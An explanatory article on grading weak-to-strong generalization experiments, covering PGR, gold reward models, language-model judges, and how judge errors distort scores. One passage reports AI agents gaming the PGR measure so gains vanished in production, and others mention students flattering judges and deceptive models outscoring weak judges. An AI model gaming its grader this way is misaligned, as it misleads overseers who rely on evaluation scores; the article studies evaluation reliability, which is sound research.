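# The judge ceiling: grading AI students that are as able as their grader

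## How weak-to-strong experiments are graded

Weak-to-strong generalization, a topic in AI alignment research, concerns what happens when a more able model learns from the labels of a less able one. Developers steer today's language models largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training makes the highly rated kind more likely. This works while the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. A model that writes code or mathematics too difficult for them to check would have to learn from ratings that are often wrong. Researchers study a scaled-down version of this situation, in which a small language model replaces the human raters, and ask how much of its ability a larger model still shows after learning from the small model's flawed labels.

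Researchers running weak-to-strong experiments need a way to measure how well the larger model, the student, did. The first experiments used tasks with answer keys. Essays and research plans have no answer key, so researchers often have a third model, stronger than both the student and its supervisor, grade them, and treat its grades as correct. The judge ceiling objection to this practice is that a grader can tell better work from worse only up to a level set by its own ability, so an experiment whose student is already close to that level cannot show whether weak supervision brings out superhuman work. Whether the objection applies to a given experiment depends on where its grades came from.

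### The basic design and its score

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced the design that later studies have reused. They worked at OpenAI with base models from the GPT-4 family, meaning models that had learned to predict text but had not yet learned to follow instructions. The largest had used about ten million times as much computation in training as the smallest. For each task the procedure runs as follows:

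1. The researchers fine-tune a small model on part of a dataset, with the correct labels. This model is the weak supervisor. They measure its accuracy on a test set, then have it label a fresh part of the data, mistakes included.
2. They fine-tune a larger model, the student, on the supervisor's labels. The student never sees the correct ones. They measure its accuracy on the same test set.
3. They fine-tune a second copy of the larger model on correct labels and measure that too. Its accuracy is an estimate of what the student could have done with perfect supervision.

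Burns and colleagues call the accuracy of the second copy the "strong ceiling". It is an upper bound on the student and has nothing to do with the judge ceiling, which is a limit on the grader. From the three accuracies they compute the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{upper bound} - \text{weak supervisor}}$$

A PGR of 1 means the student did as well with weak labels as it would have with correct ones. A PGR of 0 means it matched its supervisor, and a negative PGR means it did worse.

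In one of the paper's side experiments, on image classification, the supervisor was AlexNet, an early image-recognition network that classified 56.6% of the test pictures correctly. The student was a simple classifier on top of DINO, a more modern vision model pretrained without labels. The student reached 64.2% with AlexNet's labels and 74.9% with correct labels, so it gained 7.6 points out of a possible 18.3, a PGR of 41.5%. A student with a smaller version of DINO reached only 60.7% with AlexNet's labels, but its PGR was higher, at 57.8%, because it reached only 63.7% with correct labels. PGR measures how much of a student's possible improvement over the supervisor it achieved with the supervisor's labels, so a student can have a high PGR and still have mediocre accuracy. All three accuracies used to calculate PGR are also measured against the same answer key, so mistakes in the key can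 affect the PGR through each of them.

It is not obvious that PGR should ever be above zero, because training pushes the student to reproduce the supervisor's labels, including the wrong ones. Burns and colleagues expect that with unlimited training data, the student would reproduce all of the supervisor's errors. They hoped that the larger model had already learned most of what a task requires in pretraining, so that the supervisor's labels would only have to indicate which task to do. Some of their measurements are consistent with this. Larger students reproduced the supervisor's errors less often than smaller ones, even though they had the same training objective and more capacity to memorize.

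### Tasks with an answer key

The main experiments covered three families of tasks. The last column of the table gives the results of plain fine-tuning on the weak labels, before any attempt to improve on it.

| Task family | What the model produces | Where the correct label comes from | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language classification (22 public datasets on ethics, commonsense reasoning, sentiment and so on) | A yes or no | The dataset's own labels | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors; often above 50% for the largest students |
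| Chess puzzles | The best next move | The puzzle's solution on lichess.org, a chess website | Near zero with the smallest supervisors; above 40% at best, where supervisor and student are close in size |
| Reward modelling (data for training ChatGPT) | Which of two chatbot replies a person would prefer | The choice a human labeller made | Roughly 10%; almost never above 20% |

Burns and colleagues then improved on these figures with a different method for each family. For language classification, they added a term to the training objective that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradict the supervisor. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. For chess, they improved results by training a series of models, each labelling data for a slightly larger one. For reward modelling, they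 first trained the student on the text of the conversations without the preferences, and gained 10 to 20 points. No method worked across all three families, and they concluded that human feedback alone would probably scale poorly to superhuman models.

PGR is still in use, and much higher values than these have since appeared. In 2026 Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* compared human researchers with AI agents on a dataset of chats, using a supervisor with half a billion parameters and a student with four billion. Two human researchers spent a week on the most promising known methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents reached 0.97 after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000. But a PGR near 1 measures success on one dataset, scored in one way. The agents' gain then disappeared in production, according to the headline of The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers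 on an alignment task*, and Anthropic reported on its Alignment Science Blog that the agents had found unforeseen ways of gaming the measure.

In all three families from 2023, the correct labels were fixed before the experiment began, and neither the supervisor nor the student helped produce them. If the student disagrees with the supervisor and its answer matches the correct label, the student has done better, to the extent that the labels can be trusted, and no third model has to understand why. Some labels deserve more trust than others. A chess solution is about as reliable as a label can be. The reward-modelling labels record which reply a labeller preferred, so a student with a perfect score would predict labellers' choices perfectly, whether or not those choices were good.

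This grading requires tasks that people can already solve or check. Burns and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that there will be no ground truth labels for tasks that superhuman models can do and humans cannot evaluate, and that they used ground truth labels in their experiments only for scientific purposes.

### Outputs without an answer key

A fixed-label task has a short list of acceptable answers that someone can write down in advance, so grading means checking the model's answer against that list. A task can have fixed labels even when the model writes its answer as text. The chess students wrote out their moves, but each puzzle had only one correct first move, so grading only required comparing the student's move with it.

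Open-ended tasks have no such list. Two sound proofs of a theorem may not share a single line. Two essays on the same subject can differ in accuracy, organization and style, and a reader has to weigh these to choose between them. The merit of a research plan may become clear only after someone carries it out. Anthropic draws much the same distinction between "outcome-gradable" problems and the rest, and considers evaluation design, rather than the supply of ideas, the main bottleneck for automated alignment research.

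Burns and colleagues left complicated generative tasks to future work, although their introduction gives the example of a superhuman assistant that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. The experiments with the clearest grades therefore differ substantially from the open-ended task that motivated them, and experiments closer to that task need another method of grading.

Older automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE, developed for translation and summarization, are little help because they count the overlap in wording between an output and a reference text, so a good answer in different words scores badly. Human graders are slow and expensive, and a study that compares several training methods on several models needs thousands of verdicts. But the student in a weak-to-strong experiment is usually a modest model, because the experiment simulates a gap in ability with models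 that already exist, so more capable models are available as graders. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025), for example, studied models of seven and eight billion parameters and used GPT-4 and GPT-5 as graders, with human raters for a tenth of the sample.

### The synthetic gold standard

The practice of treating a model's verdict as the truth goes back to a study of a different problem, over-optimization in RLHF. In RLHF, developers collect human comparisons of some answers and train a reward model, a language model that outputs a single number for the quality of an answer, to predict them. They then train the chatbot against the reward model. Because the reward model only approximates human judgment, a chatbot that optimizes for it too hard ends up giving worse answers that still score well. Measuring this effect with real people would take an enormous number of comparisons.

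Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the expense of using people by replacing them with a model. They took a six-billion-parameter reward model from OpenAI's earlier work on instruction following, called it the gold reward model, and defined its scores as the ground truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as the preferred one. They then trained smaller "proxy" reward models on these labels, ranging from three million to three billion parameters, optimized answers against the proxies, and measured how the gold score changed.

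It rose and then fell. One of their methods of optimization was best-of-*n* sampling, in which a model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks its favourite. Here the gold score followed the curve

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where *R* is the improvement in gold score over the starting model and *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the selected answers have moved from what the starting model would normally write. The constants α and β depend on the proxy. The gold score peaks at *d* = α/2β, and beyond that point more optimization makes the answers worse by the gold standard. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimization. Gao and colleagues chose the formula on data up to *n* = 1,000 and then confirmed it at *n* = 60,000.

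In this study the gold model is correct by definition. That is harmless, because the study examined how an imperfect copy drifts away from its original, and this doesn't depend on how good the original's judgments are. Nor was it a problem that one of the chatbots in the experiments was as large as the gold model. Gao and colleagues acknowledged that real labels can also fail to match what people actually want, and that their setup does not capture this source of error. In a weak-to-strong experiment that uses a gold judge, however, the grades have to track the real quality of the student's work, and defining them as correct does not ensure that they do.

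The setup became common in research on reward models. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that researchers generally choose a gold model much larger than the proxy to mimic human preferences, which are too complex for a finite network to capture. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (September 2026) names the experiments of Gao and colleagues as its closest empirical precursor.

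### Language models as judges

A reward model outputs only a score. Most judges in today's open-ended experiments are instead general-purpose chatbots that read the answer, follow written grading instructions and can explain their verdicts. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), the standard reference for this practice, distinguishes several forms of it.

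In pairwise comparison, the judge sees a question and two answers, and picks the better one or declares a tie. This works well for fine distinctions, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models. The order of the answers can also change the verdict. When Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs of very similar answers and then swapped them, its verdict stayed the same only 65% of the time. They addressed this by asking twice, once in each order, and counting a win only if both verdicts agreed.

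In single-answer grading, the judge gives one answer a score, for instance out of ten. This takes less work, and the average score can replace accuracy in the PGR formula. But it can miss small differences between answers, and the scores may change when researchers switch to another judge. Open-ended tasks also have no uniquely correct answers on which to train the second copy of the student, so the formula's upper bound needs a substitute too.

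Either form can include a reference answer, a solution that the judge reads alongside the work it is grading. Zheng and colleagues tried this on ten mathematics questions, showing GPT-4 each pair of answers in both orders. With ordinary instructions, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials. Telling it to solve the problem itself before grading reduced this to 6, and giving it a reference answer reduced it to 3. The sample is tiny, but GPT-4 had written the reference answers itself, in a separate session, before seeing the candidate answers. It was therefore able to solve at least some of the problems, and the wrong answers had misled it. A reference from a more reliable source could also give a judge correct solutions to problems it cannot solve itself.

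The paper's best-known result is that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time. The test used 80 two-part questions on subjects from writing to coding, answers from six models, and 58 human labellers, most of them graduate students. On the first part of each question, GPT-4's pairwise verdicts matched the human ones in 85% of cases, while two humans matched each other in 81%. These figures exclude ties and cases where GPT-4 changed its verdict after the answers were swapped, which leaves 859 of 1,343 votes. With those included, agreement was 66% between GPT-4 and humans and 63% between humans, where guessing would give 33%. By either measure, GPT-4 could stand in for a human labeller about as well as another labeller could.

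That achievement is real but limited, because the study compared the judge with people's preferences on questions that people could assess. Agreement also ranged from around 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for the most unequal pairs, so a single average is a poor measure of how well a judge separates two strong answers of similar quality.

### The supervisor trains, the judge measures

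A weak-to-strong experiment on open-ended tasks thus has two models, besides the student, that judge answers. The weak supervisor's verdicts are used to train the student, and the gold judge's verdicts are used to measure the results. The two are easy to mix up, especially when both choose between two replies. The supervisor is supposed to make mistakes, because the experiment is about what a student can learn in spite of them, but the judge's mistakes are measurement errors.

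EleutherAI, a research group that works with open models, repeated the experiment with a supervisor of half a billion parameters and a student of eight billion. It split each dataset into four parts and used each for a different purpose. The supervisor was trained on correct labels for the first part. The student was trained on the supervisor's labels for the second, and the supervisor's labels for the third were used to decide when to stop the student's training. Correct labels were used again only in the fourth part, for the final test. PGR was positive on 21 of 25 datasets. On the other four, every model was already close to perfect, so there was no gap to recover.

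Burns and colleagues measured what happens without the third part. Their students often improved at first and then got worse as they began to pick up the supervisor's errors. On the language tasks, choosing when to stop training by the correct labels raised PGR by 10 points over choosing by the weak ones. They called this cheating and did not count it as a valid method, because it lets the labels used for grading influence training. They had also checked their methods against the correct labels many times during development, so they held back their largest model and about half the language datasets until the end.

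The same leak occurs whenever one model both trains and grades the student. Gao and colleagues used the gold model for both jobs by design. Where the grades are supposed to reflect real quality, though, the student may only have learned to produce what its grader scores highly. *Self-Evaluation Is Already There* (2026), a study of how well language models can assess their own answers, addresses this by using GPT-5.4 for the training signal and then having Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite grade the outputs as well. For the Qwen models, the three methods ranked in the same order under every judge, although their scores changed. A stable order is enough to show which method is better, but PGR depends on the sizes of the gaps between scores, which can change with the judge even when the order stays the same.

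All these experiments imitate a future in which people would both train the superhuman model and decide whether the training had worked. EleutherAI saw the difficulty in its own positive results. Even if a model happens to generalize in the intended direction, somebody has to verify that it did, and the group thought naive human supervision would not be reliable enough for this.

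## The argument that a judge's ability limits what an experiment can show

The judge ceiling argument rests on four premises:

1. A judge can verify quality only up to its own ability.
2. The gold judge is the strongest model available.
3. The students of interest are near the gold judge's level or above it.
4. Nothing else in the experiment supplies ground truth.

Therefore, the gold judge's scores cannot show that weak supervision elicited superhuman outputs.

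These premises are a reconstruction, since the argument has no canonical statement for weak-to-strong experiments. Researchers have made parts of it separately, mostly about other kinds of evaluation. The closest version is in Dietz's *LLM-Judge-as-a-System*, which is about systems that search for documents and write answers from them. Dietz argues that a judge can tell such systems apart only on dimensions that its own knowledge covers. As the systems get better at whatever the judge checks, Dietz claims, the best of them start to receive similar scores even though they still differ, because the judge has reached its "discriminative ceiling". Dietz offers this as a claim for others to test and reports no measurements of it. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) raises a related worry that newly released models may be better than any judge available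 to grade them.

### Where the premises come from

An article in ACM Queue states the first premise informally, comparing evaluating a model that outperforms you to grading your teacher's solution. This premise is the most ambiguous of the four, and the argument depends heavily on its meaning.

The second premise describes common practice. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) notes that grading by a language model requires a strong and trusted judge. If researchers had a stronger model, they could use it to check the judge's verdicts. But the strongest single model isn't necessarily the best judge they could assemble, because two weaker judges may notice different flaws. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) points out that a group of evaluators can tell apart every pair of inputs that any one member can. A panel may therefore raise the ceiling above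 that of its best member without removing it.

The third premise follows from the purpose of the research. Burns and colleagues wanted to learn about supervising superhuman models, so the results of very able students would matter most. The argument starts to apply as researchers make the experiments more like the situation they are meant to imitate, though it does not apply to the scores of students much less able than their judges.

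As for the fourth, anyone who had correct verdicts from another source could use them instead of the judge's. *A Review of Weak to Strong Generalization*, a post on the forum LessWrong, observes that by definition nobody has ground truth labels for questions nobody has answered yet. Researchers often work without such labels on easier questions too. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most existing pipelines either use the judge's outputs as ground truth or apply rough corrections, such as asking again with different instructions.

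Qiu and colleagues propose peer prediction, a method that needs neither correct labels nor a strong judge. Several models answer the same question. A separate model estimates how likely one participant's answer is, first without help and then after reading another participant's answer. That other answer earns points if reading it improved the prediction. The reasoning is that someone who understands a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong, while someone who doesn't understand it cannot predict what a better-informed person will say. Ordinary language-model judges did worse than random guessing when they faced deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, whereas peer prediction still worked when the size difference was more than a hundredfold. But because an answer earns points only by making other answers easier to predict, the method may not reward a student for a better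 solution if none of the other answers reflect what makes it better.

The conclusion also uses "superhuman" in a restricted sense, to describe outputs that people cannot verify. A model can outscore nearly everyone on a bar exam, and an answer key is enough to show that it did. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) distinguishes such results from cases in which no human can accurately verify a solution, or could do so only at prohibitive cost.

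### Solving, recognizing and ranking

The claim that a judge can verify quality only up to its own ability could refer to any of three limits:

- The judge cannot solve the task itself.
- The judge cannot recognize a correct solution when it reads one.
- The judge cannot rank two solutions that are both better than its own.

A judge's inability to solve a task does not establish the conclusion, because checking can be easier than solving. Finding the prime factors of a large number is hard, but anyone who can multiply can confirm them. *Scalable Oversight and Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, another LessWrong post, divides tasks into those people can do, those they cannot do but whose results they can evaluate, and those they can neither do nor evaluate. These groups need not be in order of difficulty. The post suggests that designing secure cryptography may be as hard as making advanced AI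 safe, and that people may have got further with cryptography simply because they have put more work into it. If that is right, a judge's ceiling could depend on the subject as much as on the judge's general ability.

Some researchers do tie judging closely to solving. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, model a judge that has no reference answer, so it works out an answer of its own and approves the student's answer if the two match. Suppose there are *k* possible answers, the judge finds the right one with probability *c*, and its mistakes fall evenly on the wrong ones. It then approves correct answers with probability *c* and wrong answers with probability

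$$\frac{1-c}{k-1}$$

The judge's verdicts carry information only if *c* is greater than 1/*k*, the success rate of random guessing. Chen and colleagues restrict the model to questions with a single answer and no grading rubric. They also note that answers are easier to verify when there is a quick test, such as checking the units.

Even in this model, a judge can correctly rank students that are better than itself. A judge that correctly answers 70% of four-option questions approves 70% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. A student that is also right 70% of the time would pass on 52% of the questions, and a student that is always right would pass on 70%. Both scores are far too low, but the better student still gets the higher one. This calculation assumes that the judge and the students make their mistakes independently, and Dorner and colleagues proved that the order can reverse when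 they don't.

The experiment is much more limited if the judge cannot recognize correct solutions. If a student proved a theorem that every mathematician who tried had failed to prove, that one proof would be a superhuman output. A judge that could confirm the proof would be enough to show this, even if it could never have found the proof itself. So where solutions are simply right or wrong, the argument's conclusion holds only if the judge cannot recognize the right ones.

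Most open-ended work is not like this. For essays or research plans, the argument only has to assume that a judge cannot rank work that is better than its own. A judge might recognize that two research plans are both better than anything it could write, but be unable to tell which of the two is better. If one is as good as the best human plan and the other is far better, the judge cannot tell human-level work from superhuman work. This assumes that the best human work is better than the judge's. A judge that already matched the best people at a task could identify superhuman work just by recognizing that it was better than its own, so the argument would also have to assume that the judge cannot recognize this.

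The limit on ranking is a weaker claim than the limit on recognizing, so it is easier to defend, but it is still disputable. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) acknowledges the view that comparing answers is easier than producing them, but maintains that how well a model performs a task may affect its validity as a judge of that task. *JudgeBench* (2024), a set of tests for judges, reaches the more optimistic conclusion that a specialized verifier trained from a weak model could judge a stronger one.

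### What a high score is evidence for

The "cannot show" in the conclusion is a claim about evidence. Suppose that a gold judge passes 92% of a student's outputs, and consider two hypotheses: that the student is at the judge's level, and that it is far above it. By Bayes' rule, the score changes the odds between them like this:

$$\frac{P(\text{far above}\mid\text{score})}{P(\text{same level}\mid\text{score})}=\frac{P(\text{far above})}{P(\text{same level})}\times\frac{P(\text{score}\mid\text{far above})}{P(\text{score}\mid\text{same level})}$$

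If both kinds of student would pass 92% of the time, the last fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. Someone who started with odds of four to one against the student being far above the judge should end with the same odds. Grading ten times as many outputs would measure the pass rate more precisely, but it wouldn't change the odds, because both hypotheses predict the same rate.

The same score can be excellent evidence that a student outperforms weaker ones. Suppose a student well below the judge's level would pass 60% of the time, and 92 of the tested student's 100 outputs pass. If each output is an independent trial, this result is about 300 billion times more likely from a student with a 92% pass rate than from one with a 60% rate. The experiment could therefore show beyond reasonable doubt that the tested student performs well above the weaker level. It would not show how far the student's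 ability exceeds the judge's.

Mahran reaches a similar result more formally. In this theory, each evaluator sorts inputs into classes whose members it cannot tell apart. Its verdict depends only on the class, so two answers in the same class receive the same verdict, however much they differ in quality. Passing a test can show that a model draws certain distinctions, but never that it draws no finer ones. Mahran adds that a pass does not reveal whether the evaluator could make fine enough distinctions for the task, so a score of 92% gives researchers no warning that their student has reached the ceiling. Harder tasks do not solve this, because they do not improve the judge's ability to tell answers apart.

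A real ceiling may be less abrupt than in this example. The student far above the judge might pass 94% of the time instead of 92%. With 100 outputs, that difference is smaller than the standard error of about 2.7 points. With 5,000, the standard error falls to about 0.4 points and the difference becomes detectable. But to interpret it, researchers would have to know what pass rate to expect from each kind of student. They could learn this only by comparing the judge's verdicts with correct ones on work above the judge's level, and under the fourth premise they don't have those correct verdicts.

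A ceiling can also distort the performance gap recovered (PGR). Suppose the judge passes 60% of the weak supervisor's outputs, 92% of the student's, and 92% of those from a model that stands in for perfect supervision. The PGR is then 1, although the stand-in model may be much better than the student in ways the judge cannot detect.

The student may still well be superhuman. If both hypotheses predict a score equally well, that score gives no reason to raise or lower one's estimate of the student's ability. Other evidence can help, including the student's results on tasks with answer keys. There are also reasons to doubt that the student is superhuman that have nothing to do with judges. A November 2025 forum post, also titled *Weak-To-Strong Generalization*, argues that if weak labels only bring out what a model learned in pretraining, the resulting model should be roughly as good as the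 best of its pretraining data, which in many fields means top human performance.

### Other faults in grading

Judges have other faults that can be mistaken for a ceiling but have different remedies. One is stylistic bias, such as scoring a padded essay higher than a concise one with the same content. Researchers can measure this bias by padding answers and then correct for it. A judge without it could still be unable to tell which of two excellent essays has the better argument.

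But bias and limited ability may be connected. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured how often sixteen judges changed their verdicts when the order of the answers changed, both on *MT-Bench* and on *JudgeBench*, which is harder for judges. Most changed their verdicts more often on *JudgeBench*, three of them at least 2.4 times as often, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so less often. One possible explanation is that a judge relies more on irrelevant cues when it cannot tell which answer is better.

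Random noise makes a judge give different verdicts on the same work. In one test in *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), a judge changed its verdict on 16.2% of repeated items even at temperature 0, the setting that minimizes randomness in a model's output. Averaging many verdicts reduces noise, but it doesn't correct a mistake the judge makes every time. *RankJudge* (2026) found more systematic errors of this kind in weaker judges, which tended to put different flaws into a single category instead of scattering their errors.

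Judges also struggle to detect small differences between students of any ability. *The Progress Illusion*, by Xu, Gaur and colleagues, found that judges' verdicts correlated poorly with human verdicts when two systems performed similarly. This can happen when both students are far less able than the judge, whereas a ceiling can hide even a large difference if both students are above it.

Benchmark saturation is a fault in the tasks. If every student solves every problem in a set of school arithmetic, they all score 100%, even with a perfect judge. Harder problems would separate them. It can be difficult to tell from the scores alone whether the tasks or the judge is at fault. In *Preserving What Matters* (2026), a study of summarization, a judge's average scores for hallucination (invented content) were all between 9.95 and 10.00 across three models and ten languages. Either the summaries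 contained almost no invented content or the judge missed it.

Saturated tasks can still yield information if a judge looks at how a model reached its answer. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) gave judges only transcripts in which models had solved the problem correctly, and used the judges' comparisons to predict how the models would do on harder problems. These predictions had about a fifth of the squared error of predictions made from the saturated scores. They were no worse for models well above those used for calibration, which is some evidence that judges can rank very able models. The evidence is indirect because the study measured how far the models exceeded the calibration set, not the judge. The method also failed badly once. Judges from late 2024 read only correct solutions from the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before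 answering, but still greatly underestimated these models' mathematical ability.

Finally, a student games its grader only if something pushes it to score well. A student that learns from a judge's scores might start to flatter the reader, which raises its scores without improving its work. Under a ceiling, the scores stay the same even though the work improves, and this can happen to a student that has had no contact with the judge. Dietz expects both problems in search systems. Systems that use a judge as a component drift towards whatever that judge rates as good, but the judge's ceiling would remain even for a system built on a completely different model.

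## What a score means when the answer key contains errors

A judge that makes mistakes may still put students better than itself in the right order, or it may reverse them, depending on which questions it gets wrong. The simplest case is a test of yes-or-no questions for which the judge has no reference answers, so its own answers serve as the key. A student's score is then the share of questions on which it gives the same answer as the judge. Suppose the judge is right on 90 of every 100 questions.

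### Nested and independent errors

Errors are nested if the better of two models fails only on questions that the worse one also fails. If the judge gets 10 of 100 yes-or-no questions wrong and a student gets 20 wrong, nesting means that the student's 20 errors include the judge's 10. The two agree on the 80 questions they both get right and the 10 they both get wrong, because a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer. The student therefore scores 90%, which is 10 points above its true accuracy. A student with a true accuracy of 90% makes the same mistakes as the judge and scores 100%.

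A student with an accuracy of 95% is better than the judge, so its 5 errors are all among the judge's 10. The two agree on 90 questions that both get right and 5 that both get wrong, and the student scores 95%. A perfect student agrees with the judge only on the 90 questions that the judge gets right, so it scores 90%. If *a* is the student's true accuracy and *c* is the judge's, the score is

$$\text{score}_{\text{nested}} = 1 - |a - c|$$

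Errors are independent if the judge is equally likely to be right whether or not the student is. The two are then both right with probability *ac* and both wrong with probability (1 − *a*)(1 − *c*), so

$$\text{score}_{\text{independent}} = ac + (1-a)(1-c) = (1-c) + (2c-1)\,a$$

With a judge that is right 90% of the time, this comes to 0.1 + 0.8*a*.

| Student's true accuracy | Score with nested errors | Score with independent errors |
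|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | 74% |
| 90% | 100% | 82% |
| 95% | 95% | 86% |
| 100% | 90% | 90% |

With nested errors, the student most like the judge scores highest, and among students more accurate than the judge, better ones score lower. A student that scores 90% could be wrong on one in five questions or on none. With independent errors, every student in the table scores below its true accuracy and none can score above 90%, but the scores still rank the students correctly.

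The difference comes from what happens to a student's score when it corrects a wrong answer. If the judge was right on that question, the student now matches the key and gains a point. If the judge was wrong, the student's old answer matched the key and its new one doesn't, so it loses a point. With nested errors, a student above the judge's level has no mistakes left on the questions the judge got right, so each further correction loses it a point. With independent errors, the judge is right on 90% of the corrected questions, so ten corrections gain nine points and lose one, for a net gain of eight.

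The same reasoning covers errors that are neither nested nor independent. When one student improves on another by correcting some of its answers, the judge ranks the two correctly if it is right on more than half of the corrected questions. If it is right on exactly half, they tie, and if it is right on fewer, the better student scores lower. Even a judge with 90% overall accuracy could rank two excellent students in the wrong order, because they differ on only a few questions, probably hard ones, and the judge could be wrong on most of those.

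In the independent case, the judge's scores still separate a student at 95% from a perfect one, but this takes more data. If each student answers a separate sample, telling a student at 90% from one at 95% requires about three times as many questions as with a correct key, because the gap between their scores shrinks from five points to four and the scores are noisier.

### The effect on the performance gap recovered

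These errors also affect the performance gap recovered (PGR), which is the student's gain over its supervisor as a share of the possible gain. If the supervisor's true accuracy is 70%, the student's is 85%, and the upper bound from training on correct labels is 95%, the student has gained 15 of a possible 25 points, a PGR of 60%.

If the errors are nested, the same judge gives the supervisor 80% and both the student and the upper bound 95%. The measured PGR is 15 out of 15, or 100%, which suggests that weak supervision lost nothing, even though the student's true accuracy is 10 points below the upper bound's. The two get the same score because the student is five points less accurate than the judge and the upper bound is five points more accurate. A student with a true accuracy of 90% would score 100%, for a measured PGR of 133%. That would at least alert researchers to a problem, which a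 PGR of 100% might not.

With independent errors, the three scores are 66%, 78% and 86%. All three are wrong, but the PGR is 12 out of 20, or 60%, which is correct. The judge's errors add the same constant to every score and shrink every difference by the same factor, and both effects cancel in the formula. PGR is therefore more robust to random grading errors than the accuracies used to calculate it. The effects cancel only if the judge passes correct answers at the same rate for all three models, and wrong answers at the same rate too. With nested errors, the judge passes a third of the supervisor's wrong answers, two thirds of the student's and all of the upper-bound model's, so the effects don't cancel.

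### Rankings on real benchmarks

Dorner and colleagues prove this reversal for yes-or-no classification, assuming that every student is right wherever the judge is right. A student's score then equals the judge's accuracy plus the student's error rate, so it falls as the student improves, and the judge ranks the students in reverse order of their true accuracy. The assumption has some empirical support, since earlier research on classifiers found that the better of two models is mostly right wherever the worse one is.

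Dorner and colleagues illustrated the theorem on MMLU, a benchmark of four-option questions in 57 subjects. The judge was GPT-4, which answers 84% of the questions correctly. The students included Claude Sonnet and two fictitious models, made by correcting enough of Claude's wrong answers to raise its accuracy by 5% or 10%. Using GPT-4's answers as the key reversed the true ranking, putting GPT-4 first and the fully correct answers last.

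The improved models were fictitious, so this test shows what can go wrong but not how often it does. In a second test, with real models, Llama 3 70B, which answers 79% of MMLU questions correctly, supplied the answer key for the ten best models on a public leaderboard in July 2024. The resulting ranking was badly scrambled but not reversed, as expected if the models share some but not all of their errors with the judge.

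A third test used a simulated judge that gave the correct answer 60% of the time and otherwise picked a wrong one at random. It preserved the ranking of the models almost perfectly, doing better than Llama 3 70B even though it was 19 points less accurate.

### Why a high agreement rate is not enough

Researchers usually defend a judge by reporting how often its verdicts agree with trusted ones. Dorner and colleagues proved that this figure is a poor guide to the error in a student's score. If a judge agrees with the ground truth on a fraction *r* of a student's outputs, the score can be too high or too low by as much as 1 − *r*. It is too high by the full amount if the judge's only mistakes are passing wrong answers, and too low by the full amount if its only mistakes are rejecting correct ones.

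In the nested example, the judge agrees with the ground truth on 90% of verdicts for every student. The judge's mistakes are all undeserved passes for the student at 80% and all undeserved failures for the perfect student, so the two get the same score despite being 20 points apart. In general, the agreement rate *r* alone guarantees a correct ranking only for students that differ by more than 2(1 − *r*). At the 85% agreement between GPT-4 and human experts on *MT-Bench*, that would be 30 points. The best models often differ by only a few points, and Dorner and colleagues calculate that a judge would need an agreement rate above 99% for every model to rank them reliably.

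This is a worst case, and a judge whose mistakes go in both directions will do better. But a useless judge can also have a high agreement rate. Suppose a student is right 95% of the time and a judge passes 95% of its outputs at random. The judge agrees with the ground truth on 90.5% of the outputs and gives the student the correct score, 95%, but it would give any other student the same score.

### Correcting the judge with trusted labels

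If researchers can get trusted verdicts on a small sample of a student's outputs, they can measure the judge's error on that student and subtract it. Dorner and colleagues analyse a method of this kind called prediction-powered inference. The judge grades a large number of outputs, *N*, and both the judge and a trusted source grade a small random sample of *n* others. Writing *s* for a trusted verdict and *s̃* for the judge's, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the estimate of the student's accuracy is

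$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\tilde s_i \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(s_j - \tilde s_j\right)$$

The first term is the judge's ordinary score, and the second is the correction. For example, the judge passes 86% of 10,000 outputs from the student at 95% in the independent case. Suppose researchers then collect trusted verdicts on 500 outputs, and 475 are passes, while the judge passed only 430 of the same outputs. The judge's pass rate on the sample was 9 points too low, so the corrected score is 95%.

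A real sample would not come out so neatly, but the estimate is right on average whatever kind of mistakes the judge makes, including nested ones. Precision is harder to achieve. Grading more outputs with the judge can make the first term as precise as needed, but the second still depends on 500 labels. If the judge's verdicts are only weakly related to the trusted ones, using them just adds noise. An improved version of the method therefore takes a weighted average of this estimate and the plain average of the trusted labels. With the best weights, it is never less precise than the labels alone.

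The question is then how many extra labels the judge's verdicts are worth. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the trusted ones, then even with unlimited verdicts from the judge, the *n* trusted labels count as at most

$$\frac{n}{1-\rho^2}$$

labels without a judge. Dorner and colleagues proved that no other unbiased method can do better, using a standard lower limit on the variance of such estimates.

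### Why the labels count at most double

The main theorem shows that ρ² is at most one half when the judge agrees with the ground truth at least half the time and the student is at least as accurate as the judge. The judge can therefore at most double the effective number of trusted labels. With 500 trusted labels, researchers can do no better than they could with 1,000 and no judge, even if the judge grades a million outputs.

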